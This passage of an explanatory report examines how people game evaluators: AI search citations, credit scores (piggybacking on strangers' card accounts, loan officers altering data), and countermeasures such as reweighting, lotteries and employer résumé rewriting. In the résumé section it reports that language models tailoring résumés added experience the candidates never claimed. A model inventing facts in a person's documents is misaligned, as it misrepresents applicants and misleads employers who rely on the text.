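The most detailed recent measurement is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covers 55,393 trending US searches run in March and April 2026. The searches returned 7,583 AI Overviews with about 61,000 citations. The table compares these citations with the ordinary links on the first page of results.

| Share going to | AI Overview citations | First-page links |
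|---|---|---|
| The 5 most frequent sites | 20% | 47% |
| The 10 most frequent sites | 30% | 55% |
| The 100 most frequent sites | 57% | 72% |
| Social media, video and forum sites | 14% | 50% |

AI Overviews cited a wider range of sites than the first page of search results listed. They cited YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today most often. About 30% of the sites cited in an AI Overview did not appear on the first page, so some publishers with poor rankings get cited. But the study did not sort sites by size, and a rarely cited site is not necessarily a small business.

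Among sites with a credibility rating, the cited ones also scored higher than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower than the first three links, which people are most likely to read. It is therefore unclear whether a searcher who used to click on the top result now gets a better source.

Other systems differ widely in what they cite. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 sites accounted for 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. Social platforms provided 8.5% of citations in AI Overviews but only 0.1% in ChatGPT's search, according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026). Among Chinese systems, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 20 sites received 71% of the citations on Baidu's Wenxin and 21% on DeepSeek. One system may therefore cite a small site often while another almost never does, and a large firm can more easily bear the cost of optimising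 for several systems.

### Who pays for a gamed ranking

New companies already struggle to appear in AI answers. Martinez describes Sharma's study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99% of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3% of answers to general questions about that kind of product. This could happen without gaming by competitors, because new products have fewer pages written about them.

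*User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues in which AI search favoured third-party coverage over companies' own sites. A startup can rewrite its own site cheaply, but it may need a publicist to get coverage elsewhere. AI search could therefore favour firms that can pay for publicity, though nobody seems to have measured whether the effect varies with firm size.

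AI summaries also reduce what a site earns from being visible. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A fall of that size would raise the cost per visit of the small site's £5,000 overhaul from 25p to about 40p. This loss leaves small sites with less money to respond to competitors who game the system, although gaming does not cause the loss.

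Honest sellers lose recommendations directly. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, CORE succeeded so often on ChatGPT that each of the other five equally good versions ranked first for less than 5% of brands on average. Four of those five had also been rewritten, so using a GEO tool did not protect a seller from a competitor with a better one.

Searchers in that experiment would have lost nothing, because all the products were the same. In a real market, their loss depends on how much worse the promoted product is, and there is little direct evidence of how large that loss is. The Bevendorff study suggests that readers of product reviews were getting lower-quality text, but it did not track what they bought.

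Stricter filters would protect searchers and honest sellers from some of this but would harm others. Martinez warns that a filter against promotional writing could penalise small publishers for legitimately describing their own products, while a lenient one favours whoever can produce the most pages. HouseFresh's owners have reason to fear both being penalised by a strict filter and being outranked under a lenient one.

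## Credit scores

A borrower who successfully games a credit score takes on a debt that may harm her more than a refusal would have. Gaming can therefore harm the borrower herself, as well as the lender and honest borrowers.

### What a score predicts and what a borrower can change quickly

An American credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall seriously behind on a debt. The two main brands are FICO, from Fair Isaac, and VantageScore, which belongs to the three national credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' records from lenders. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, its developers built version 4.0 from 45 million anonymised credit files by checking which borrowers defaulted within 24 months. The score draws on payment history, utilisation, the age and mix of accounts, new credit, balances and available credit. Chase's *What is the VantageScore® 4.0 credit model?* lists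 the weights as 41% for payment history and 20% for utilisation.

A good payment history takes years to build, but utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower is using, can change in weeks. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit has a utilisation of 50%. If she pays off $800 from her wages, it falls to 10% and she owes less. If she borrows the $800 from her brother until her mortgage goes through, it also falls to 10%, but her total debt hasn't changed and she has gamed the score. This should work less well on newer scores, because VantageScore 4.0 and FICO's latest version, 10T, use up to two years of past balances instead of only the current one.

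A borrower can also gain years of payment history almost overnight by becoming an authorised user of another person's credit card, who can spend on the card without being liable for the debt.

### How a rule for married women let strangers rent a credit history

In the early 1970s, lenders often reported a couple's joint accounts to the credit bureaus in the husband's name alone. His wife had no record of her own and could struggle to borrow. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve implemented it through Regulation B. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that Regulation B requires lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider that account when the spouse applies for credit.

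Lenders generally reported every authorised user without marking which ones were spouses. Developers of credit scores could not tell spouses from other relatives or strangers, so FICO traditionally counted all authorised users' accounts as if the users owned them. An account's full history also appeared on the user's record as soon as she joined it, so a 20-year-old student could have a spotless card account opened before she was born.

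In 2007, companies began selling people a place on a stranger's credit card account to raise their credit scores. A customer paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the company found a cardholder with a good record who would add them. The cardholder could earn about $200 a month, and the customer never received the card or its number. This practice is called piggybacking, although people also use the word when a parent adds a child to an account.

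In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next score would ignore authorised users' accounts. According to an article published by the University of Illinois that year, the change would affect over 50 million people, including newly divorced women and students whose parents had added them to their accounts. In a survey by Credit.com, 61% of people who said they were authorised users were women. Fair Isaac eventually kept the accounts in the score but gave them less weight.

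### Who had these accounts, and who could gain from one

Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested how much these accounts matter. They used a national sample of credit records from June 2003 and followed the borrowers until December 2004. Of these records, 232,467 contained enough information to score. The researchers lacked access to FICO's formula, so they built a model that imitated the industry's methods. Their model scores people by percentile, so a score of 25 means that a quarter of people score the same or lower. One point equals roughly five points on the FICO scale.

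The researchers first calculated how much existing authorised-user accounts contributed to the scores of people who had them. They then simulated piggybacking by adding one excellent account to everyone's record. The account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

| Group | Share with authorised-user accounts | Average effect of existing accounts on those who had them | Average gain from the simulated account |
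|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35.0% | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| White | 39.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 |
| Black | 19.9% | −0.2 | +7.5 |
| Hispanic | 31.3% | 0.0 | +7.1 |
| Married women | 53.6% | +0.6 | +4.9 |
| Married men | 42.9% | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| Under 30 | 20.1% | +1.0 | +10.1 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 11.0% | +4.8 | +19.4 |

Existing authorized-user accounts added very little to average scores in any demographic group. Even without these accounts, married women had slightly higher scores than married men, and both had about 17 accounts of their own. The problem that led to Regulation B had largely disappeared by 2003, perhaps because the law had worked.

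The simulated account had a much larger effect on people with "thin files", meaning two or fewer accounts of their own. Their average score rose from 44.6 to 64.0, equivalent to nearly 100 points on the FICO scale. Among the roughly 56,000 people with subprime scores, the lowest category, over a quarter moved up at least one category. Half of the subprime borrowers with thin files moved up, compared with only 8% of those with two or more recent missed payments.

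Black people would have gained more than white people from an excellent account, but only half as many had an authorised-user account of any quality. Their accounts were also typically weaker, with balances averaging 31% of the limit, compared with about 10% for white authorised users. People usually join the accounts of relatives, so a family's existing credit position probably explains much of this difference.

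The simulated gain is close to the most a borrower could get, since many real accounts are newer or have higher balances. Avery and colleagues could not tell how many people had rented accounts, and their data predate the companies that made account rental a business.

### What happens when the score ignores these accounts

Avery and colleagues also rebuilt their model without any information from authorised users' accounts. The scores of people who had such accounts fell by only 0.3 points on average. Because the scale is a ranking, everyone else's scores must have risen by about 0.2 points on average. But authorised users with thin files lost an average of 5.2 points, or about 26 on the FICO scale. Changes within this group varied widely, with 37% losing more than 7.5 points and 21% gaining more than 7.5.

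The model's overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.1 to 57.0 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. Among people with thin credit files, it fell from 42.7 to 40.2, because the lender knew little else about them.

Removing an input that people can game may hurt some of the people it was meant to help. If credit scores ignored records on other people's accounts, a young wife with one card of her own and a long record on her husband's account would probably lose points, even if she had paid his bills for years. But as long as scores count those records, a stranger can buy the same record.

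The study probably understates this loss because it covered only people with at least one account of their own, leaving out anyone whose entire record came from someone else's card. John Ulzheimer, then president of Credit.com, warned in 2007 that these people would lose their scores under Fair Isaac's original plan and would probably be refused credit.

However, the accuracy figures come from a period when most authorised users were probably relatives of the cardholder. If two relatives share money, or one would help the other through a bad month, the cardholder's account helps predict whether the authorised user will repay, but a stranger's account has no such value. If renting accounts to strangers became common, authorised-user accounts would predict repayment less well, and removing them could make the score more accurate.

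### Is it gaming when a parent does it?

A wife who manages the household's bills is not gaming her credit score when it counts her husband's card, because the card's payment record partly reflects her own conduct. A father who adds his daughter to an old account but doesn't give her the card is harder to classify. Being added does not immediately make her more likely to repay a loan, so this is gaming by the neutral definition. Yet her score may become more accurate if he would cover her payments in an emergency. If he gives her the card and she learns to manage it, some of the change in her score reflects improvement.

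A stranger added for a fee gets neither practice nor support, so only her score changes. Lisa Zarikian of the credit bureau Equifax objected to counting either kind of account, arguing in a statement published by insideARM that being an authorised user does not show that someone can pay their own debts. The Federal Reserve results slightly weaken Zarikian's argument, since the accounts did help to predict repayment, especially for people with thin credit files.

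The distinction between parents and strangers is clearer for accuracy than for fairness. Suppose three 22-year-olds each have one credit card and a score just below a lender's pass mark. One passes after her mother adds her to an excellent account for free. Another passes after paying a company $1,500 to be added to a stranger's account. The third has neither a creditworthy relative nor $1,500, and the lender refuses her. A rule that stopped only the rentals would protect the lender from the second borrower, but the first would keep her advantage over the third.

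When a lender approves everyone above a set score, a rented account doesn't directly displace anyone, but it can make other borrowers pay more. Suppose that 3% of the 1,000 honest borrowers in a score band default, and that 100 people with rented accounts enter the band, 15% of whom default. The lender expected 3 defaults from the newcomers and gets 15. If each default costs $5,000, the extra 12 cost $60,000. The lender could recover this by charging all 1,100 borrowers about $55 more each, which few of them would notice.

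### How FICO and VantageScore treat authorised users in 2026

myFICO's *How do authorized user accounts impact the FICO Score?* explains that recent versions of the score give these accounts less weight than a borrower's own, while older versions treat the two the same. FICO describes version 10T, its newest for mortgages, as placing less emphasis on them specifically to reduce the risk from rentals. This is a compromise between keeping the accounts and removing them, and Avery and colleagues did not test it.

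The older versions still matter because mortgage lenders use them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages and guarantee them for investors, have relied since the late 1990s on Classic FICO, a version from before Fair Isaac reduced the weight of authorised users' accounts. Their regulator has approved 10T, but it was still pending at both companies in late September, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026). A rented account can therefore still count in full towards a mortgage, the largest loan most people take out, although a lender may examine the account separately.

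The original VantageScore, launched in 2006, ignored authorised users. Version 4.0's treatment of them is less clear, since VantageScore's answers to lenders do not mention them. The question is becoming more important, because 37% of September's applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

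Companies still sell access to strangers' credit card accounts. An industry press release in the National Law Review, *Tradelines Remain Legal Amid 2026 Regulatory Scrutiny in U.S. Credit Markets*, says the practice is legal but concedes that newer FICO models have made the boost to a customer's score less reliable. A customer may not know which model her lender uses, so she could pay for an account that hardly affects the score her lender sees. Her score could even fall, since the cardholder's missed payments and high balances would also appear on her record. The cardholder takes a risk too, because a customer who obtains a card directly from the bank can legally spend on the account and leave the cardholder with the debt.

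### Rent, utility bills and bank accounts

People with little credit history can also build a record through rent and utility payments, without needing a creditworthy relative. All VantageScore models use these payments when someone reports them to the credit bureaus, and FICO 10T counts reported rent. The newer VantageScore 4plus also uses data from bank accounts that the borrower chooses to link, according to Credit Karma's *Everything to know about the VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring model*.

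Unlike a rented card account, a tenant's rent record shows whether she has paid her own bills, and it is harder to buy from a stranger. But she gets no credit for payments her landlord doesn't report, and a reported missed payment may leave her worse off than if the landlord had reported nothing.

When sharing data is optional, borrowers with something good to show will tend to share it. If enough of them do, lenders may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign, even from people who simply value their privacy. Borrowers who link their bank accounts could also be tempted to move a relative's savings in before applying. There is little public evidence on how often either happens. In a field experiment in Kenya, researchers studied gaming of another new kind of data by scoring people's phone behaviour.

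Scoring more people also does not guarantee that more people will get loans. VantageScore says it can score about 33 million more people than conventional models, partly because it accepts shorter and less recent credit histories. By its own count, just over 10 million of them score 620 or more, which could make them eligible for a mortgage. The other two thirds probably have scores too low to help them buy a home.

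### Loan officers who change the answers

Loan officers sometimes game the credit scores they are supposed to apply. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's system rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using data such as income, debts and an outside credit score, and automatically rejected any rated worse than a fixed cut-off.

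Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the data and try again. Their bonuses, worth up to a quarter of their salary, depended mainly on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid. Most did not know that one of the bank's systems recorded every attempt.

In one case from May 2009, a customer asked for €4,000 and the officer entered existing debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the monthly income entry from €1,900 to €1,950, which was not enough, and then cut the debt entry to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer next tried debts of €19,000, which failed, and returned to €10,000. The bank made the loan 13 minutes after the first attempt.

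Repeated attempts could also be honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues compared default rates. If officers were only correcting mistakes, loans that took many attempts should default no more often than others with the same final rating. Among loans that ended exactly at the cut-off of 11, 7.83% of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 10.11% of those with more. Before January 2009, when the cut-off was 14, the figures at the cut-off were 7.09% and 12.15%. At better ratings, where officers had less reason to manipulate anything, the difference was not significant. Loans also defaulted more often when officers made the changes quickly or reduced the customer's recorded debts and costs.

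The bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications initially rated 12 averaged 1.93 attempts when that rating was good enough to pass, and 2.76 after the change. The stricter cut-off thus moved the gaming to a new group of borderline customers.

The officers collected their bonuses, and the bank bore the losses on the defaults. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg et al., 2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, or €1.50 a year for every €100 of shareholders' money. An experiment at another lender is further evidence that pay was responsible. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports that when the lender switched loan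 officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume, they made 31% more loans and the default rate rose by 28%.

### Lenders who sell the loan or choose the score

A lender that sells its loans can pass the defaults on to investors. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied American subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006, when lenders sold a growing share of them. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as whether the borrower was about to lose her job. Lenders had less reason to find out such things if they were going to sell the loan.

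The two visible measures explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. A statistical model based on loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, especially for borrowers with low credit scores. Falling house prices contributed to the error, but about half of it remained when Rajan and colleagues allowed for them. Borrowers with the same score had become riskier because lenders had stopped turning away those with hidden problems, which didn't require anyone to falsify a score. Investors who trusted the old relationship between scores and defaults overpaid for the loans.

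A similar dispute now concerns American mortgages. Lenders selling to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, and their errors are independent. If a lender always submits the higher score, its submissions will be 10 points too high on average. The two scores actually use much of the same data, so their errors are correlated and the inflation should be smaller.

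The consulting firm Milliman analyzed more than 45 million mortgages in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025). It estimated that default rates among borrowers with similar scores are about 30% higher on average when lenders can choose which score to use. Milliman has a commercial interest, because FICO commissioned its later comparison of the newest scores, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026).

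VantageScore, which also has an obvious interest, rejects the charge in *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"*, arguing that the government deliberately let lenders choose between scores to encourage competition. That is a good answer to an accusation of cheating, but choosing the higher score still makes a borrower look safer without making her more likely to repay. Some borrowers pay less as a result, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac carry the extra risk. If the two companies raise their fees to cover it, borrowers whose two scores agree will pay more without benefiting from the choice.

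### When the gamer gets the loan

Whether gaming helps a borrower depends on whether the lender would have been right to refuse her. If she can afford the loan and her score is low only because she has little credit history, gaming prevents a mistaken refusal. She gets a home or a car, and the lender gets a customer who pays. If she cannot afford it, she may lose the deposit, the car and any fee she paid for a rented account, and the default will make her next loan harder to get. She cannot tell in advance from the credit bureaus' records whether she can afford the loan, and a notice explaining an earlier refusal may help only a little.

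The European bank's customers give a rough idea of how often such loans go wrong. Among loans at the later cut-off that took more than two attempts, about 10% defaulted within a year. Not all of these loans involved manipulation, and some borrowers will have defaulted later or gone without other things to keep up their payments. But most got money that an honest rating might have denied them and were still repaying a year later.

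The others may not have known that anyone had gamed the system on their behalf. The customer whose recorded debts fell from €23,000 to €10,000 still had all of their earlier debts, plus another €4,000. The loan officer had no financial reason to ask whether the customer could afford that, and a customer reassured by the bank's approval would have been relying on a figure the officer had changed.

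## Designing evaluators that reward gaming less

The European bank whose loan officers altered customers' recorded debts could have relied less on figures that officers typed in themselves, asked customers for documents, or investigated officers who kept trying new numbers. Employers, colleges and search engines have similar options. Each makes gaming less rewarding, but most also burden people who never gamed anything.

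### Giving less weight to what people can easily change

An evaluator that notices gaming will often recalibrate. Suppose links from other sites no longer predict quality as well as they did, so a search engine reduces their weight to match. Website owners respond to the new rule, and the engine recalibrates again. Eventually the weight may settle at the level that best fits the data generated under it. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, this weight is still too high.

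In their numerical example, gaming ability and natural action (what people would do if nobody were judging them) vary equally and independently. The table shows the average squared error at different weights, calculated from their formula.

| Policy | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility of gaming | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recalibrate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
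| Choose the most accurate weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0.68, the evaluator makes the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly would make its evaluations barely worse. A lower weight also gives people less reason to game, which makes the data more informative. For a small reduction, this gain outweighs the loss.

The evaluator then has to keep the weight at 0.59. People game less at that weight, and the cleaner data seem to justify raising it to 0.74, but raising it would increase gaming again.

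Competition makes it harder for an evaluator to give less weight to a feature that can be gamed. Google can do this and expect website owners to change their behaviour, but a single college that gives the SAT less weight will hardly affect how much students cram, because other colleges still use the test. The college also loses information that its competitors have. Frankel and Kartik therefore see a possible role for government intervention in markets with many evaluators.

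The best candidates lose some credit for their merit. In the example, a website 10 points better than average gets 5.9 points of credit on average, instead of 6.8 after ordinary recalibration, and one 10 points worse loses 5.9 points instead of 6.8. The ranking is still more accurate overall because gaming distorts it less. The advice can also be wrong if the evaluator values the ability to game, as an employer might if that ability reflects a capacity for hard work.

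### A field experiment with Kenyan phone users

Recalibration doesn't always settle on a stable rule. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the recalibrated rule alternated between relying heavily on the easiest feature to game and almost ignoring it. In every reported round, its squared error was more than 150 times that of a rule that anticipated gaming from the start. The researchers then tested that kind of rule on real people.

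They chose Kenya because many lenders there offer small loans through mobile phones and score borrowers partly by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Some people game the scores. One man studied a lender's decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded phone use, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could compare ordinary phone use with survey answers about income and other characteristics.

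In other weeks the app paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent. This showed how hard each behaviour was to game. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to rewards as the number of people called during working hours. Incoming calls were about half as easy to change as outgoing ones, presumably because they need someone else to ring. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

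Finally, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. The standard rule for income added about 6 shillings for every ten calls and deducted about 4 for every ten texts. The rule that anticipated gaming still added about 5 shillings for ten calls, but deducted only 1 for ten texts and another 1 for ten evening texts. Someone who sent 100 fewer daytime texts to look richer would gain about 40 shillings under the standard rule and 10 under the other.

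The researchers randomly varied which rule people faced and whether the app disclosed it. When the app did, participants saw the formula in plain words and could use sliders to calculate their payment (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). The table shows the typical error in payments (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
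|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When both rules were secret, the standard rule and the rule that anticipated gaming performed about equally well. Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate. The rule that anticipated gaming, when disclosed, was about 9% less accurate than the secret standard rule.

This is the best evidence that reweighting works on people who have money at stake. But phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment therefore shows that a rule can be made harder to game, but the rule it tested was never very accurate. For the income challenge alone, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

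The method also requires an evaluator to know how easily people can change each feature. An experiment can measure this, but at some expense. The appendix tests a cheaper approach that estimates it from answers to hypothetical questions. For income, this approach achieved about 80% of the improvement predicted for the experimental estimates, but for intelligence it achieved none.

Honest people can still lose under a rule like this. A Kenyan whose texting really reflects a high income gets less credit for it, because the rule cannot distinguish her from someone who stopped texting to get the money.

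### An employer that rewrites every résumé

Employers can also try to give all applicants the same help. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose this for résumés because they found that applicants' AI tools differed in quality. For each of several technology jobs, they took 50 résumés from people in the advertised occupation and 50 from people in another. Eight language models then rewrote them, and an open-source program scored every version by how closely its words matched the job advertisement.

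The better models made unqualified people's résumés for a product manager's job at DoorDash score about as well as qualified people's originals. In the wider study of 520 résumés, GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, while the cheaper Mixtral raised about half. Price only roughly tracked performance, since DeepSeek-V3 was among the best models and cost less than half as much as GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Pagan and colleagues more recently found that the choice of tool usually made only a modest difference.

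Rewriting a résumé a second time changed its score very little, so an employer's rewrite should help applicants who haven't already used a good tool much more than those who have.

Under the two-ticket scheme, the employer has its own language model rewrite every résumé it receives. The employer scores both the submitted version and the rewrite, because rewriting sometimes lowers a score, and uses the higher of the two. It does not need to know which applicants used AI.

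Suppose two equally qualified applicants have résumés that would fall just short of the pass mark without help. One pays for a good tool that gives her a 60% chance of passing, and the other has a weaker tool that gives her a 20% chance. The employer's rewrite has a 50% chance of passing for either applicant. The first applicant now fails only if both versions fail, which happens 40% × 50% = 20% of the time. The second fails 80% × 50% = 40% of the time. Both do better, and the gap between their chances halves from 40 to 20 percentage points. The table extends the example to more rewrites, assuming that each has an independent chance of passing.

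| Employer's rewrites | Applicant with the better tool passes | Applicant with the weaker tool passes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 5 | 99% | 97.5% | About 1 |

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that AI tools change a résumé's style but not its facts, and that people with better tools are no more or less qualified than people with worse ones. Under these assumptions, if the pass mark stays the same, the scheme never widens the gap between the two groups and never reduces the share of qualified people who pass in either group.

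That condition rules out the subsidy paradox, in which an evaluator helps disadvantaged candidates and then becomes stricter. In their argument, Cohen and colleagues assume that the employer tolerates no false positives, so it sets the passing mark at the lowest score that no unqualified applicant can reach. If the employer's tool is no better than the best one applicants already use, it cannot raise an unqualified applicant's score any higher than that tool could, so the old mark still keeps every unqualified applicant out. With a stronger tool, the employer might have to raise the mark.

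For many rewrites, the theorem instead requires the employer's tool to be at least as good as the best one any applicant uses. The influence of each applicant's tool then shrinks exponentially towards zero. An employer can meet both requirements by using the same model as the best-equipped applicants.

Repeated rewriting can let unqualified applicants through if the employer's pass mark is imperfect. If an unqualified applicant has a 2% chance of passing on each rewrite, 20 independent rewrites give her a 33% chance of passing at least once. Real rewrites of one résumé resemble each other, so both this risk and the benefit to qualified applicants should grow more slowly than if the rewrites were independent.

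### Results on real résumés

To test the scheme with one rewrite, Cohen and colleagues used their 520 résumés, half from project managers and half from designers of apps and websites. For each job, they counted people from the other occupation as unqualified. The employer and a randomly chosen half of the applicants could use GPT-4o. The other applicants had a weaker tool or none.

| Job | Tool available to the other half | Qualified people accepted: usual method | Qualified people accepted: two tickets | Gap between halves: usual method | Gap between halves: two tickets |
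|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | −1 point |

The scheme helped most when half the applicants had no AI. When that half had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, the scheme had little left to correct. Many jobseekers who use AI today are probably closer to the second case, so the scheme would mainly help people who write their own résumés.

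Even in the best result, the employer rejected 62% of qualified people, because it set a very high passing score to keep unqualified people out. In one check, the passing score rose from 84.3 to 86.1 out of 100 under the scheme, though it rose only about half a point when the researchers also varied who belonged to each group. An employer with 20 interview places would fill all 20 with or without the scheme, so the scheme would move places from applicants with better tools to applicants with worse ones. Applicants who write unusually well would also lose some of their advantage.

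### Would it survive AI judges and invented facts?

The program in these tests matched words, so the results don't show how the scheme would work with a screener that scores AI writing higher. In principle it should help, because the employer's rewrite gives every applicant a version in the higher-scoring style. Using the screening model for the rewrite would also cancel much of any bias toward its own text.

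An AI screener might score its own rewrites of résumés so highly that nearly every candidate does well, making it hard to tell good candidates from poor ones. An employer could check for this by adding résumés of known quality and seeing whether the better ones still score higher.

Invented facts are a more serious problem. When Cohen and colleagues first asked models to tailor a résumé to a job advertisement, the models often added experience with project-management tools and methods that the candidate had never mentioned. The researchers then switched to a more general request that forbade new facts. They inspected only a sample of the resulting résumés and found no invented facts in it.

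If an employer uses software to rewrite applications, the software may add a qualification that the applicant never claimed. The employer may then interview her because of it and could blame her for the false claim. Rewriting also does nothing about applicants who lie. It improves the wording of false qualifications as well as true ones, so applicants who lie keep their advantage over those who are honest.

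### A lottery near the cut-off

Candidates gain most from gaming when a small rise in score turns a certain rejection into a certain acceptance. A lottery near the cut-off makes the same rise worth less. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 candidates have honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with honest scores of 0.5 or more are qualified. A place is worth 1, and raising a score by 0.05 costs 0.20 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Every pass mark from 0.60 to 0.75 led to 150 errors.

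Suppose the evaluator instead rejects everyone below 0.375, accepts everyone above 0.625 and holds a lottery in between, with the chance of acceptance rising steadily from 0% to 100%. Raising a score by 0.05 now adds at most 20 percentage points to a candidate's chance, which is worth 0.20. Members of A would at best break even by gaming, and members of B would lose, so neither group has a reason to do it.

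| Rule | Unqualified accepted, A | Unqualified accepted, B | Qualified rejected, A | Qualified rejected, B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.60 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Lottery from 0.375 to 0.625 | About 31 | About 31 | About 31 | About 31 | 125 |

The lottery makes fewer errors than either pass mark and divides them equally between the groups. Candidates also stop spending money on gaming. Braverman and Garg prove a related result for rules based on a single feature. They score each rule by its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, and show that under fairly standard assumptions about costs, the best randomised rule gives nobody a reason to game.

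One objection is that about 62 qualified people lose their places by chance. Half of them belong to group A, whose qualified members would all have passed at either pass mark. A rejected candidate who scored 0.55 could fairly complain that someone who scored 0.45 got in.

A fixed pass mark can be arbitrary too. At a mark of 0.70, a member of A with an honest score of 0.45 can just reach it by spending nearly all the place is worth. Another member with an honest score of 0.449 spends nothing and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that under broad conditions a fixed mark always treats some nearly identical people very differently, both in whether they pass and in what they spend. A random mark avoids this if it is not too likely to fall within any narrow range of scores. Zuo and Khalili use linear programming to find the most accurate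 distribution of marks that meets this requirement.

But their formulas let each candidate respond to the cut-off as if they already knew it. People would then keep gaming, and similar people would get similar treatment only on average over many draws. To remove the reason to game, the evaluator has to hold the lottery after applications close.

An evaluator may find it difficult to keep a promise to hold a lottery. Once nobody games, the evaluator in the example could accept everyone above 0.50 and make no errors. Candidates who expect this will game again. The law may also require identical treatment for identical applicants. Where there are many evaluators, a candidate can enter many lotteries. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three colleges has an 87.5% chance of at least one place if the draws are independent.

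Braverman and Garg suggest giving the evaluator less precise information instead, for example by restricting what it may see. The evaluator then cannot go back on its promise, because it never receives the exact score. They construct cases in which added noise improves overall accuracy and makes accuracy equal across groups. Some deserving people still lose out by chance, but the evaluator no longer knows who they are.

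### Evidence that is harder to fake

An employer can ask applicants to do part of the job under supervision. An applicant for an accounting job might spend two hours reconciling accounts on a computer without a chatbot. She can still practise beforehand, but that would probably make her better at reconciling accounts. A take-home exercise offers much less protection against gaming because the employer cannot see who or what completed it.

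The main cost is time. The table gives the hours that 300 applicants for one job would spend in total, not counting travel.

| Who takes the supervised task | Applicants' time |
|---|---|
| All 300, for two hours | 600 hours |
| All 300 for 20 minutes, then the best 20 for two hours | 140 hours |
| Only the 20 whom the résumé screener ranked highest | 40 hours |

The cheapest option still lets the screener decide who gets tested, so a strong applicant who falls to 21st because others gamed the screener never gets to show what she can do. Testing everyone solves this, but then the 299 applicants who aren't hired have worked for nothing. A jobseeker who did a two-hour task for each of 30 employers would spend 60 hours on them, or a week and a half of full-time work.

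Some applicants can find that time more easily than others. One with a full-time job or small children may drop out, while one with savings can attend every test. If so, the employer has replaced one unequal burden with another. Paying applicants £15 an hour would compensate them, but testing all 300 would then cost the employer £9,000. A short test for everyone, followed by a longer one for those who do best, is probably a sensible compromise for most jobs.

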